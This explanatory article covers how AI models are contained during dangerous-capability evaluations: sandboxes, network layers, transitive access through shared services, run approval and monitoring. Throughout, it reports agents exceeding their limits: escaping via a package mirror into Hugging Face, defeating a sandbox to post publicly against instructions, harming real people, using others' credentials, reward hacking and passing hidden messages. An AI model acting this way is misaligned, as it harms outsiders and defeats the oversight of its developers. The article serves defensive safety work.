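# Containing highly capable AI models during evaluation: isolated test environments, approval of runs and chain-of-thought monitoring

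## What containment is and why dangerous models are tested at all

Containment is the set of barriers, permissions and procedures that keep an AI model under test from acting on anything outside the test. It became necessary when developers began to connect language models to tools, because a model that can run commands on a computer can cause harm directly, not only through the people who read its answers. The companies that build the most capable models also set them tasks such as breaking into software, to find out how well they do. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got past the barriers around one such test and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

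### Evaluations, agents, runs and sandboxes

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, before or apart from its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* separates tests of capability, for example in hacking or biology, from tests for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* that it checks whether agents bypass explicit denials, hide from users what stopped them, destroy or expose data, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Behaviour tests need containment as much as capability tests do, because the testers are trying to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI's audits have found models using other people's credentials and trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data.

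An agent is a model connected to tools such as a browser or a shell (a program that accepts typed commands), so that it can act over many steps. The model writes a command, the software around it executes it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. An evaluation usually consists of many runs, often at the same time.

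A sandbox is a computing environment that limits what the code and agents inside it can reach. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, an article about the company's coding agent, gives some everyday examples. To have photographs sorted, a user might block the network, so that nothing can leave the machine, and let the agent read and change a single folder of pictures. For a code review, the user might allow access to online documentation and make the source files read-only. Two common kinds of sandbox are the container, which shares the core of the host computer's operating system, and the virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the work from the physical machine more strongly.

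A sandbox restricts an agent's access, but the agent can still cause harm through the access it has. OpenAI points out that an agent could plant harmful code in a file it has permission to change, and that a program outside the sandbox might later run that file. Evaluators therefore have to consider what happens to an agent's output as well as what the agent can access.

### A cyber evaluation from task to score

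ExploitGym is a cybersecurity evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the environment in which OpenAI ran such tests. Each run started in a fresh container with a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. Separate controls governed the container's network connections, since some runs were meant to have no internet or tools at all, while others needed limited browsing or package installation. The container got packages from an internal mirror, a service inside OpenAI that supplied copies of public software, so it did not need to contact the public sources directly.

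The agent then gets its task. In a typical cyber test, this is a piece of software with a flaw and a goal the agent can reach only by exploiting that flaw, such as reading a file the software should protect. The agent inspects the program, forms a guess, tries it, reads the error message and tries something else. The run ends when the agent submits a result or hits a limit on time or steps. An automated grader checks the result. If 60 runs out of 200 succeed, the score is 30%.

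A grader of this kind checks the outcome and has little information about how the model reached it. This allows reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Looking up a published solution is an obvious example. The agents in the July incident went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host material relevant to their tasks, including solutions.

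It would be safer to give the agent no real tools. In some of OpenAI's behaviour tests, a separate language model makes up the tool responses, using a snapshot of the files and a record of earlier tool calls. But the agent may notice inconsistencies in these responses, recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. More capable models are better at spotting such inconsistencies, so crude simulations are least informative for the models that most need containment.

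### Why developers turn the safeguards off

To guard against misuse, developers train the models that customers use to refuse certain requests. They also run separate programs, called classifiers, that block requests and outputs that look dangerous, such as those that would help someone attack a computer system. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its production classifiers to estimate the most the model could do. With the classifiers on, a low score could have meant either that the model lacked the skill or that a classifier had blocked its work.

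The developer needs to know which, because the measured capability determines how strong the safeguards have to be. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, a model that reaches "High" capability cannot be deployed until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At "Critical" capability, safeguards are also required during development. If the test underestimates the model, the safeguards will be too weak, and a customer who gets around the model's refusals may be the first to discover what it can do. The same reasoning applies to tests of behaviour, since OpenAI acknowledges that safeguards that block a model's actions limit what it can learn about how the model would act without them.

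A model may also lack refusals because it is unfinished. OpenAI notes in its October 2026 post *Securing our frontier model training environment* that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training.

The drawback is that the test runs without protections that a customer's session would have. The models in the July incident lacked OpenAI's deployed cyber safeguards, its system prompts (standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation) and its auto-review system, which checks potentially risky actions. OpenAI concluded afterwards that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. OpenAI was judging its own product, but its conclusion is plausible because the classifiers exist to catch high-risk cyber activity. That doesn't mean OpenAI should have left the safeguards on, because in a cyber evaluation the assigned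 work and the forbidden act both involve exploiting a flaw, and often only the target differs. A classifier that blocked attacks on outsiders would probably block much of the test as well.

Tests like this are hazardous, and their results are less informative than one would like. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to evaluate them in contexts where the models believe nobody is watching. Still, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another research nonprofit, considers evaluation results some of the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models.

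The better argument for testing is that the model already exists and runs inside the company during training, whether or not anyone measures what it can do. OpenAI accepts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability. After the July incident, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It treated the hazard as a reason for stricter containment and a slower pace, but continued testing.

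### Theft, misuse and models that act outside their task

Security around AI models serves several aims, which people often confuse. One is to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. The defences resemble those around other valuable secrets. Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* lists among OpenAI's measures a service for storing keys, access limited by role, and multi-party approval, which means nobody can open a sensitive resource alone.

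A thief can also copy some of a model's abilities without touching the weights, by training another model on its outputs. This technique, called distillation, has legitimate uses too. ANI's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attacks that try to extract a model's protected reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra under its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These results don't show whether an agent can get out of a sandbox.

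Another aim is to keep people with ordinary access from misusing the model, for example by asking for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Refusals and classifiers are the main defence. Developers also investigate suspicious accounts and restrict some capabilities to vetted professionals. A capability test deliberately removes these protections, and it involves no malicious users for them to stop.

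Containment deals with the remaining problem, a model that acts outside its task even though nobody has stolen it or asked it to do harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI had a model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service. The contest's public instructions call for entries on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox should have blocked the submission, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then posted its entry publicly. Earlier models had given up when blocked. OpenAI attributes the difference to persistence, the same quality that makes a model useful on long tasks. The company closed the entry quickly, but other contestants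 had already seen the method and later used it.

Containment addresses a threat from inside, whereas protecting a model's weights from theft means keeping outsiders out. A model under test already has permission to run code and may have working credentials. Some measures help with both problems, such as blocking outgoing connections, which hinders both a thief copying weights and an agent trying to reach the internet. But a company can protect well against theft and misuse and still have a poor record on containment.

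### Four layers of protection

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, explains them as follows. Alignment makes the model itself behave as its developers intend. Sandboxing, together with other security measures, limits the files, tools and networks the model can access. Blocking safeguards judge users' requests and the model's actions and stop the dangerous ones. Monitoring finds abnormal behaviour so that people can investigate and, if necessary, intervene. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert people in time to act.

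OpenAI shifts the weight among these layers as a model moves from research to release:

| Stage | How the model is in use | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use inside isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work, outside the isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Wide use by individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the event |

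Developers rely on isolation and monitoring during research because alignment is least certain then. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI holds that, in the present state of research, nobody can rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. The company gives three other reasons for strictness at this stage. Research models may not have gone through the safety training and reviews that precede a release. Research sometimes uses much larger set-ups than customers do, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI put to work on a famous mathematical problem about the flow of fluids. And in training, models take huge numbers of actions without a person checking each one.

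A capability test is a harder case than research in general because the testers have removed the blocking safeguards and cannot yet count on alignment, which leaves two of the four layers. Safety then depends heavily on whether those two fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each fails once in a hundred runs (nobody has published real failure rates of this sort). If the failures are independent, both layers fail together once in 10,000 runs. If a single fault, such as a compromised service that both rely on, disables them at once, they can fail together as often as once in a hundred runs. OpenAI similarly concluded after the July incident that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must be independent of one another.

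In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because nobody specifies the steps, the model may learn any habit that raises the score, including reward hacking. Agents often have the same tools in this training as in evaluation, and OpenAI used the same container system for both, so a weakness in containment can affect either training or evaluation.

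Chain of thought is the text a model writes as intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. It can contain details that the final response leaves out, so a monitor that reads it may catch a problem early. OpenAI gives the example that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that does not. In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a model wrote in its reasoning that it was working around a security scanner. Much of the argument for monitoring depends on how often models disclose such behavior in their reasoning, which a single case does not show.

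### Questions to ask about any test

The most important questions about any test are what the model can reach, who can stop it, and whether anyone would notice if it went outside its task.

Any account of what an agent can reach has to include indirect routes. An agent with no internet connection may still have access to an internal service that has one, such as a package mirror.

Stopping a run takes both a mechanism and a person or system with the authority to use it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI announced in November 2026. Every research job must obtain an identifier from Control Room, and the software that produces the model's output checks with it whether the job may continue. Once somebody orders a stop, the output ends within 35 seconds, and if Control Room itself fails, the software refuses all requests. However, the 35 seconds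 start only when the order arrives, and someone must first notice the problem. In July, for example, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on the 19th, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended.

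## Deciding how strictly to contain a test and who must approve it

Testers must decide how strictly to contain a run before it starts, when they know least about what the model will do. Strict containment takes time. OpenAI reported that raising the security of its research environments in August 2026 took substantial engineering work and delayed its frontier research. A developer therefore needs rules about which runs require the strictest containment, and people with the authority to hold back a run that doesn't meet those rules.

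### What triggers strict containment

The strictness of containment usually depends on how capable the model is. In August 2026 OpenAI began to require its strictest security for every workload that involved Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. It applied the same rules to all its other cyber-related work, regardless of the model. Including cyber work is sensible, since a model in a cyber evaluation practises the skills it would need to break out.

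Internet access and missing safeguards add to the risk. After incidents in some outside organisations' tests of its models, OpenAI said it would review how it assesses requests to enable internet access or lower safeguards. On 16 October 2026 the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, published ten practices for incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. The agencies had particularly in mind unreleased, cutting-edge agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order tells agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) Johnson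 (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes the document as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests, though companies are free to ignore it.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold and the decision of 7 August

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new pathways. Only the Critical level requires OpenAI to reduce the risk sufficiently during development.

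In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out:

- With no human help, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the people who maintain the software) in many well-defended critical systems, and write working attacks that use them, at every level of severity.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

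A model could meet the second condition without finding any zero-days, for example by combining known weaknesses in a way that defenders had not foreseen.

In early August 2026, several days of internal evaluations showed that Astra was much better at coding and cybersecurity than earlier models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. OpenAI acted because it could no longer show that Astra met neither condition, although it had not yet shown that Astra met either one.

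OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, sandboxed execution, and better protection of the model's weights. It also introduced monitoring for every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and said it would recommend security controls to outside testers who ran higher-risk evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

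OpenAI also paused certain frontier training for two weeks that summer, but that was a response to the Hugging Face incident. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. If it had waited for that conclusion before tightening containment, it would have spent another 25 days training and testing a Critical model under the older controls. The "cannot rule out" standard worked well here, although one case is little evidence of how often it will delay work on models that turn out to be less dangerous.

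The Critical threshold is too high to serve as the main trigger for strict containment. Astra, the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical, took no part in the Hugging Face incident. The models that broke into Hugging Face had therefore not been designated Critical, and a rule requiring extra safeguards only at that level would not have applied to them. OpenAI's newer rules start at a lower level and require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had rated High.

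### What the published frameworks require before release

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, identifies nine recurring elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards at release and conditions for halting development. Containing models during evaluation is not one of the nine.

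One of the nine, drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, makes containment harder because it tends to mean more tools, more attempts and fewer safeguards. Seven of the companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, say they intend to do this. A developer can follow such a policy closely and still run a poorly contained test.

The three companies describe the danger differently. Google DeepMind's framework, in the version METR examined, defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes measures against it. It has separate levels for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment. The misalignment levels are closest to the concern of containment because they cover harm that needs no malicious user. Anthropic's policy at the time paired each capability threshold with required deployment and security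 safeguards. Both companies also had conditions for halting development, but before release their policies dealt mainly with theft of the weights and whether work on a model should continue. OpenAI's rule for Critical models covers development more explicitly, since it requires safeguards whether or not the company plans to release the model.

Anthropic has since weakened its commitment. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, in February 2026 it withdrew an earlier pledge to pause, arguing that the world would be less safe if one company stopped while its rivals raced ahead. That argument is weaker against delaying a test than against halting development. Postponing one dangerous evaluation until its environment is secure delays a company by days or weeks, and work on the model can often continue in the meantime.

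Anthropic no longer promises in advance to pause development, but it did pause some work that summer when containment failed. After models in its cyber evaluations reached real systems, it paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly stopped its internal ones. Reuters reported on 31 August that external testing had resumed with new safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and that some remained closed until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring tools.

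The content of these frameworks matters more now that the law refers to them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves this purpose and also summarises the company's approach under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If companies included rules for containing test runs in such frameworks, a careless test could breach a legal duty as well as an internal rule.

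### Choosing containment before the results are in

When a capability threshold determines how strictly to contain a model, the developer must choose the containment for the first test before any results show how dangerous the model is. The developer therefore relies on a forecast, usually based on the previous model.

Astra's evaluations show how such a forecast can go wrong. OpenAI built a benchmark from 20 serious, previously disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The task was to exploit these known flaws, but Astra discovered and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser's sandbox and gained full control of a well-defended operating system. Test environments also rely on operating systems and software barriers, so the testers learned from the evaluation itself that the model could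 defeat barriers of the same general kind.

A developer can rely less on the forecast by scaling up in steps. While its largest training run was on hold, OpenAI did smaller-scale training and evaluation to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Each step gives a better basis for judging the next, though a larger run may still produce abilities that the smaller ones showed no sign of.

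A developer can also assume that a capable model may act beyond its remit, and limit in advance how far it could go. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, adopted this approach after an incident of its own, and its *Incident Report* (2026) argues that evaluators should do the same. Testers then don't have to predict whether the model will try to leave the test, but they still have to predict how skilled an attempt would be.

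Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that much outside testing also comes too late. Outside evaluators often see a model shortly before its release, after it has run inside the company for months. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". The incidents of 2026 support his view. Testing the finished model could not have prevented the contest entry that an OpenAI model posted in public, described above, or the intrusion into Hugging Face, because both came from internal evaluation.

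Apollo Research wants independent organisations to assess training runs as well as finished models. It accepts that a developer knows far more about its own training than any outsider, but argues that spotting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, takes skills that product development does not require. An outside group could build those skills by working with several developers, and could examine confidential material and publish only its conclusion. Apollo concedes that this works only if assessments become normal across the industry, because a single cooperative developer would not give evaluators enough to specialise in.

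Testing earlier means evaluators don't have to forecast as far ahead, because they can compare each version of a model with one from a few weeks before. It also requires many more tests, each with its own containment, and many of these tests are on models that have not finished their safety training.

### Approval by more than one person

Since the forecast may be wrong, it matters who accepts the risk. Multi-party approval means that no one can start, widen or resume a dangerous run alone. It has two precedents. Under the two-person rule, which armed forces apply to nuclear weapons, nobody may be alone with the weapon or its controls. Under separation of duties, which comes from accounting, the employee who requests a payment may not also approve it. In an evaluation, a researcher who wants to give an agent internet access would need the consent of someone who has no stake in the result.

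The rule protects against one person's haste, carelessness or malice, and against an intruder who has taken over one employee's account. It also forces the person who wants the run to explain it to someone else, which may be its main benefit in practice.

OpenAI's listed security measures include multi-party approval for access to sensitive resources such as model weights. An engineer who could not copy the weights without a colleague's consent might still be free to start an evaluation alone, because an evaluation needs only the model's outputs. OpenAI's announcements of 7 and 18 August do not specify who cleared each workload to resume after the July incident or how many people had to agree. AISI's incident report likewise does not identify who approved internet access for its agents. The US agencies come closer to a rule for runs, recommending that organisations start or resume training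 runs and evaluations only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk.

A second approver adds little if both rely on the same information. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a test that the security company Irregular ran on an OpenAI model, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated but had access to the public internet. More approvers would not have caught the problem if they had all read the same description of the set-up. An approver needs evidence from another source, such as the result of the security team trying to reach the internet from inside the environment.

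Shared incentives and deadlines have a similar effect. If two approvers work for the same manager, and that manager has promised results by Friday, both have a reason to accept a weak answer. Senior leaders can refuse more easily than a junior engineer, but they are also responsible for meeting release dates and keeping up with competitors. The agencies recommend bringing in independent auditors to assess controls and monitoring, which helps as long as the auditors report before the run starts. Ideally, an approver should have a separate line of management and nothing to lose from a delay.

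### OpenAI's review bodies and the safety case

OpenAI has published much more about who reviews its models than about who approves individual runs. In 2023, OpenAI said the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* created a Safety Advisory Group of experts from across the company, with a fast-track process for emergencies. Under the 2025 version, the group reads a Capabilities Report, which assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which describes the protections and how the company has checked them. The group judges the remaining risk and may recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protection, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

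In May 2024, OpenAI announced that its board had a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety decisions (OpenAI, 2024). The committee reviewed the safety assessment for the release of o1, an early reasoning model, and OpenAI said the committee would receive regular reports on current and future models. In a summary of its commitments, OpenAI (2025) describes the committee's role as overseeing major model releases.

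Both bodies have the advantage of facing less pressure from daily deadlines than a research team does. But they make decisions about models as a whole, and evaluating one model may involve thousands of runs with different tools and network settings. A board committee cannot inspect each run. It could instead set the conditions that every run must meet and leave individual approvals to people closer to the work.

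Those conditions can be written down as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Engineers have long used safety cases in hazardous industries such as nuclear power. For an evaluation, the main claim might be that the run will not harm anyone outside the test. The supporting claims would be that the agent cannot contact outside systems, that a monitor would notice an attempt, and that staff could stop the run in time. Each claim needs evidence, for instance from people who have tried to break out of the same environment.

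A safety case puts the burden of proof on those who want to run the test and requires them to state their assumptions. AISI had judged the risk of giving agents internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A safety case that named the models covered by the judgement would have lapsed when a stronger one arrived, and someone would have had to make the decision again, though the lapse would not have helped AISI predict what the new model would do.

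A safety case can also mislead, because its writers usually want the run to go ahead and a long document can make weak evidence look strong. Reviewers should spend most of their time on the claim that would do the most damage if it were wrong, and ask what result would have disproved it.

### How AISI paused its tests and resumed them

AISI has published an unusually clear example of conditions for resuming tests. On 28 July 2026 it discovered that agents in a cyber evaluation had taken unsanctioned action against real people, using internet access that AISI had deliberately given them. The agents had not broken out of the sandbox. AISI had approved a set-up that allowed too much, so a stronger sandbox alone would not have helped.

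The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and named three changes that it would make before resuming them:

| What had gone wrong | What AISI committed to change |
|---|---|
| Agents in this kind of test had open internet access by default | Finer network controls, and an active justification for any internet access |
| General security monitoring noticed the activity only afterwards | Monitoring built for the evaluation, able to flag or block actions as they happen |
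| Some task instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules | Evaluation designs that assume agents may overstep, with checks that the intended solution works |

On 1 October, about nine weeks after the discovery, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made all three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity authority. AISI described this as the first phase of the work and resumed most of its evaluations.

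The procedure had three strengths. AISI published its conditions before it met them, so outsiders could check whether it did what it had promised. Each condition addressed a cause that the investigation had found. AISI also did not restart everything at once.

Its main weakness is that AISI set the conditions and then judged for itself whether it had met them. The commitments contained no measurable standard, such as the share of forbidden actions that the new monitoring must catch in a trial. AISI said it planned an independent review by METR, but did not make the review a condition for resuming, as it should have for tests this dangerous. Nine weeks may have been too short for a full review, but an outsider could have checked the three changes in that time.

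### What approvers should know before they sign

Approvers should get written answers to five questions and keep them with a record of the exact configuration and the names of those who agreed to it. SC Media's commentary compares this to the records software companies keep when they change a live system, which let an investigator find out months later what ran and who approved it.

1. What can the agent reach? The answer should include indirect routes, such as a package mirror. The US agencies recommend a strict allowlist, which blocks every destination that the operator has not expressly permitted, and a monitored gateway for the traffic that remains.

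2. What does the monitoring cover? Staff need to know which actions are out of bounds before they can recognise one, so the agencies advise operators to define the permitted scope for each agent. They also suggest placing canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent has gone somewhere it should not be.

3. Who can stop the run? Somebody with that authority must be on duty for as long as it lasts, including nights and weekends, and must not need permission from the team that wants the result. It helps if stopping is the default, as it is at OpenAI, where staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

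4. What would end it? The agencies recommend shutdown policies for unintended activity, for failed controls, and for monitors that break down or that someone has tampered with. A broken monitor should end a run even if the agent has apparently done nothing wrong, because nobody can tell any longer whether it has. The team should agree on these conditions in advance, since a run that is close to finishing is hard to give up.

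5. What must change before it resumes? Repairing the known fault may not be enough. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July 2026, blocked a route that its agents had used to gain extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and resumed its cyber evaluations. The intrusion into Hugging Face followed later that month. The agencies advise operators to confirm before any restart that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms all work. Approvers should also ask why the original safeguards missed the problem, and whether the same mistake could have affected other runs.

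## Building a test environment and listing what the model can reach

Approvers can find out what an agent can reach only if the people who built its environment know. Their work used to be easier because OpenAI's earlier models gave up when something blocked them. A barrier that held against those models may never have been seriously tested.

OpenAI now sets a stricter standard. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI's October 2026 post on securing its training environment, which calls for a strict boundary around the resources an agent may use, one that holds "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". Telling the model to stay off the internet does not meet that standard. Playtech's *OpenAI își izolează modelele AI de internet în timpul antrenării*, a Romanian news report, points out that a rule in ordinary language cannot guarantee that a model won't try a forbidden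 action, so the limits also have to be technical.

### The layers, from the inside out

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restructured its research systems to use sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines around the sandboxes, and network barriers around the whole cluster of connected computers. OpenAI's incident report also describes two separate sets of network rules and separate protection for the services that agents still need. Each layer relies on an assumption, and the other layers provide protection if that assumption is wrong.

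The innermost layer limits what the agent's commands can do on the computer where they run. The agent works from an ordinary user account without administrator rights and can open only the files its task requires. Credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to other systems, should be just as limited. Ideally, a key works for one run and one purpose, and expires when the run ends. In OpenAI's old environment, many workloads used the same key to the package mirror, which made it hard to tell which run did what. OpenAI removed that key from new workloads in July, and has also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it doesn't need them.

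Reduced privileges work only if the operating system enforces them correctly. Containers on the same machine share the operating system's kernel, so one flaw in the kernel can expose the machine and every other run on it.

A virtual machine gives the run its own operating system, so the run doesn't rely on a shared operating-system core, and an agent that takes full control of the system controls only a simulated computer. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code that models write. It also requires stronger isolation for software that could be compromised while processing a model's output, such as an automated grader that opens files in which the agent may have planted harmful code.

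Relying on a virtual machine assumes that the software simulating the hardware has no exploitable flaws and that runs on the same physical processor cannot affect each other. Neither is certain. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI's own red-teaming agents found ways to exploit such flaws and to make one run affect another. A virtual machine also doesn't by itself limit network connections. In July, an agent with full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped it, but it later got out through the package mirror.

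The first set of network rules applies to the individual sandbox and should be a strict allowlist, as the US agencies recommend. The agent can still reach every destination on the list. The rules have to be kept outside the virtual machine, because an agent in control of the machine could otherwise rewrite them. OpenAI says it designed its new controls to prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries or creating new paths out.

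At the edge of the cluster, gateways and firewalls check the traffic again. This second set of rules helps if the sandbox's rules contain a mistake, or if an agent has escaped to the physical machine and sends traffic from there. The two sets are independent only if they are written separately and protected by different administrators' keys. If the same configuration file generates both, one typing error can let traffic through both.

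Rules at the edge of the cluster only control traffic that passes through the edge. OpenAI lists several ways around it, including shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links. For instance, if a cloud storage folder is accessible from both inside and outside the cluster, someone outside can read a file that an agent wrote inside, without either of them making a connection that the firewall forbids. Rules at the edge also don't prevent one run from contacting another within the cluster, so OpenAI's network controls limit internal destinations as well as external ones.

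The firewalls must still let agents contact the services they need, so OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing those services. Removing a service is the most reliable fix when the work allows it. Otherwise, giving each evaluation its own copy of the service limits the damage if an agent takes it over. OpenAI also monitors approved connections for signs of intrusion, data leaving the environment and unusual volumes of traffic.

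### Transitive access and how to find it

Transitive access means reaching a forbidden system through a permitted one. The workloads in the July incident had no direct internet access, but OpenAI concluded that this restriction was insufficient when workloads could reach and exploit services that had their own connections.

A package mirror creates such a route even in ordinary use. When an agent requests a piece of public software, the mirror supplies its own copy if it has one. If not, a typical mirror fetches the software from a public source, stores it and passes it on. The agent's request has then caused a connected machine to send a message to the outside, even though the agent itself has not touched the internet. In 2026, agents at OpenAI used the mirror to get onto the internet and to leave messages for one another, which disproved the assumption that the mirror was safe because it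 contacted only public software sources.

To find routes like this, builders should list every service the run can contact, then everything those services can contact, and continue until they find no new systems. For each system, they should record the credentials it holds, since an administrator's key allows far more than an anonymous connection. They should also record whether the agent can write data there or only read it, because two runs can communicate through any place where both can write. If a chain of connections ends at the internet, another organisation's system or another run, someone has to close it or explicitly accept the risk.

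For a run that uses a few common services, the start of the list might look like this:

| The run can contact | That service can contact | Credentials it might hold | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Public software sources and its own storage | Key to the storage | Load the packages in advance and remove the outside connection |
| Store of saved web pages | Live websites, if it fetches missing pages | Keys for paid sites | Supply saved pages only |
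| Name service, which turns website names into numerical addresses | Other name services on the internet | None | Answer only for internal names |
| Logging service | Dashboards outside the cluster | Key for sending data out | Accept entries from the run and return nothing |
| Login service | The company's central account system | Power to issue keys | Give the run a short-lived key and no access to the service |

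The name service is easy to overlook because almost every program uses one. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, a news report from October 2026, says that a misconfigured name service gave an OpenAI research model limited internet access that September.

Builders should fill in the list as if an agent had already taken over every service on it. For the mirror, that means listing everything its computer could contact, including systems the mirror has no reason to use. OpenAI designed its new architecture on a similar basis, assuming that an agent might compromise any one workload, service or machine through an unknown flaw. The company aims to ensure that no single compromise would give the agent internet access.

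A mirror loaded in advance needs no connection to public sources. A separate machine outside the cluster can download the software, and staff can check it before they copy it in. Requests for anything else will fail, so researchers have to predict which packages each task will need. A missing package can make a task unsolvable, which was one of the causes of the incidents in 2026.

The list also goes out of date quickly. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* relays a post by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who says that thousands of researchers constantly create, modify and test environments. A list written by hand may be wrong within a month, so it is better to generate it from the machines' actual settings and regenerate it before each high-risk run. Even an up-to-date list will miss connections that an unknown flaw makes possible.

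### Why one shared service can matter more than three layers

The earlier example, in which one fault disabled two layers at once, extends to an evaluation of many runs. The figures are again hypothetical.

Suppose an environment has three independent layers, each of which fails once in 100 runs. An agent escapes only if all three fail in the same run:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

In an evaluation of 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.999999^1000, or about 0.1%.

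Now suppose that all three layers let the agent contact a shared service, and that once in 1,000 runs the agent uses this service to bypass all three. The chance of an escape in one run rises to about 0.001001, nearly all of it due to the service. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.998999^1000, or about 63%.

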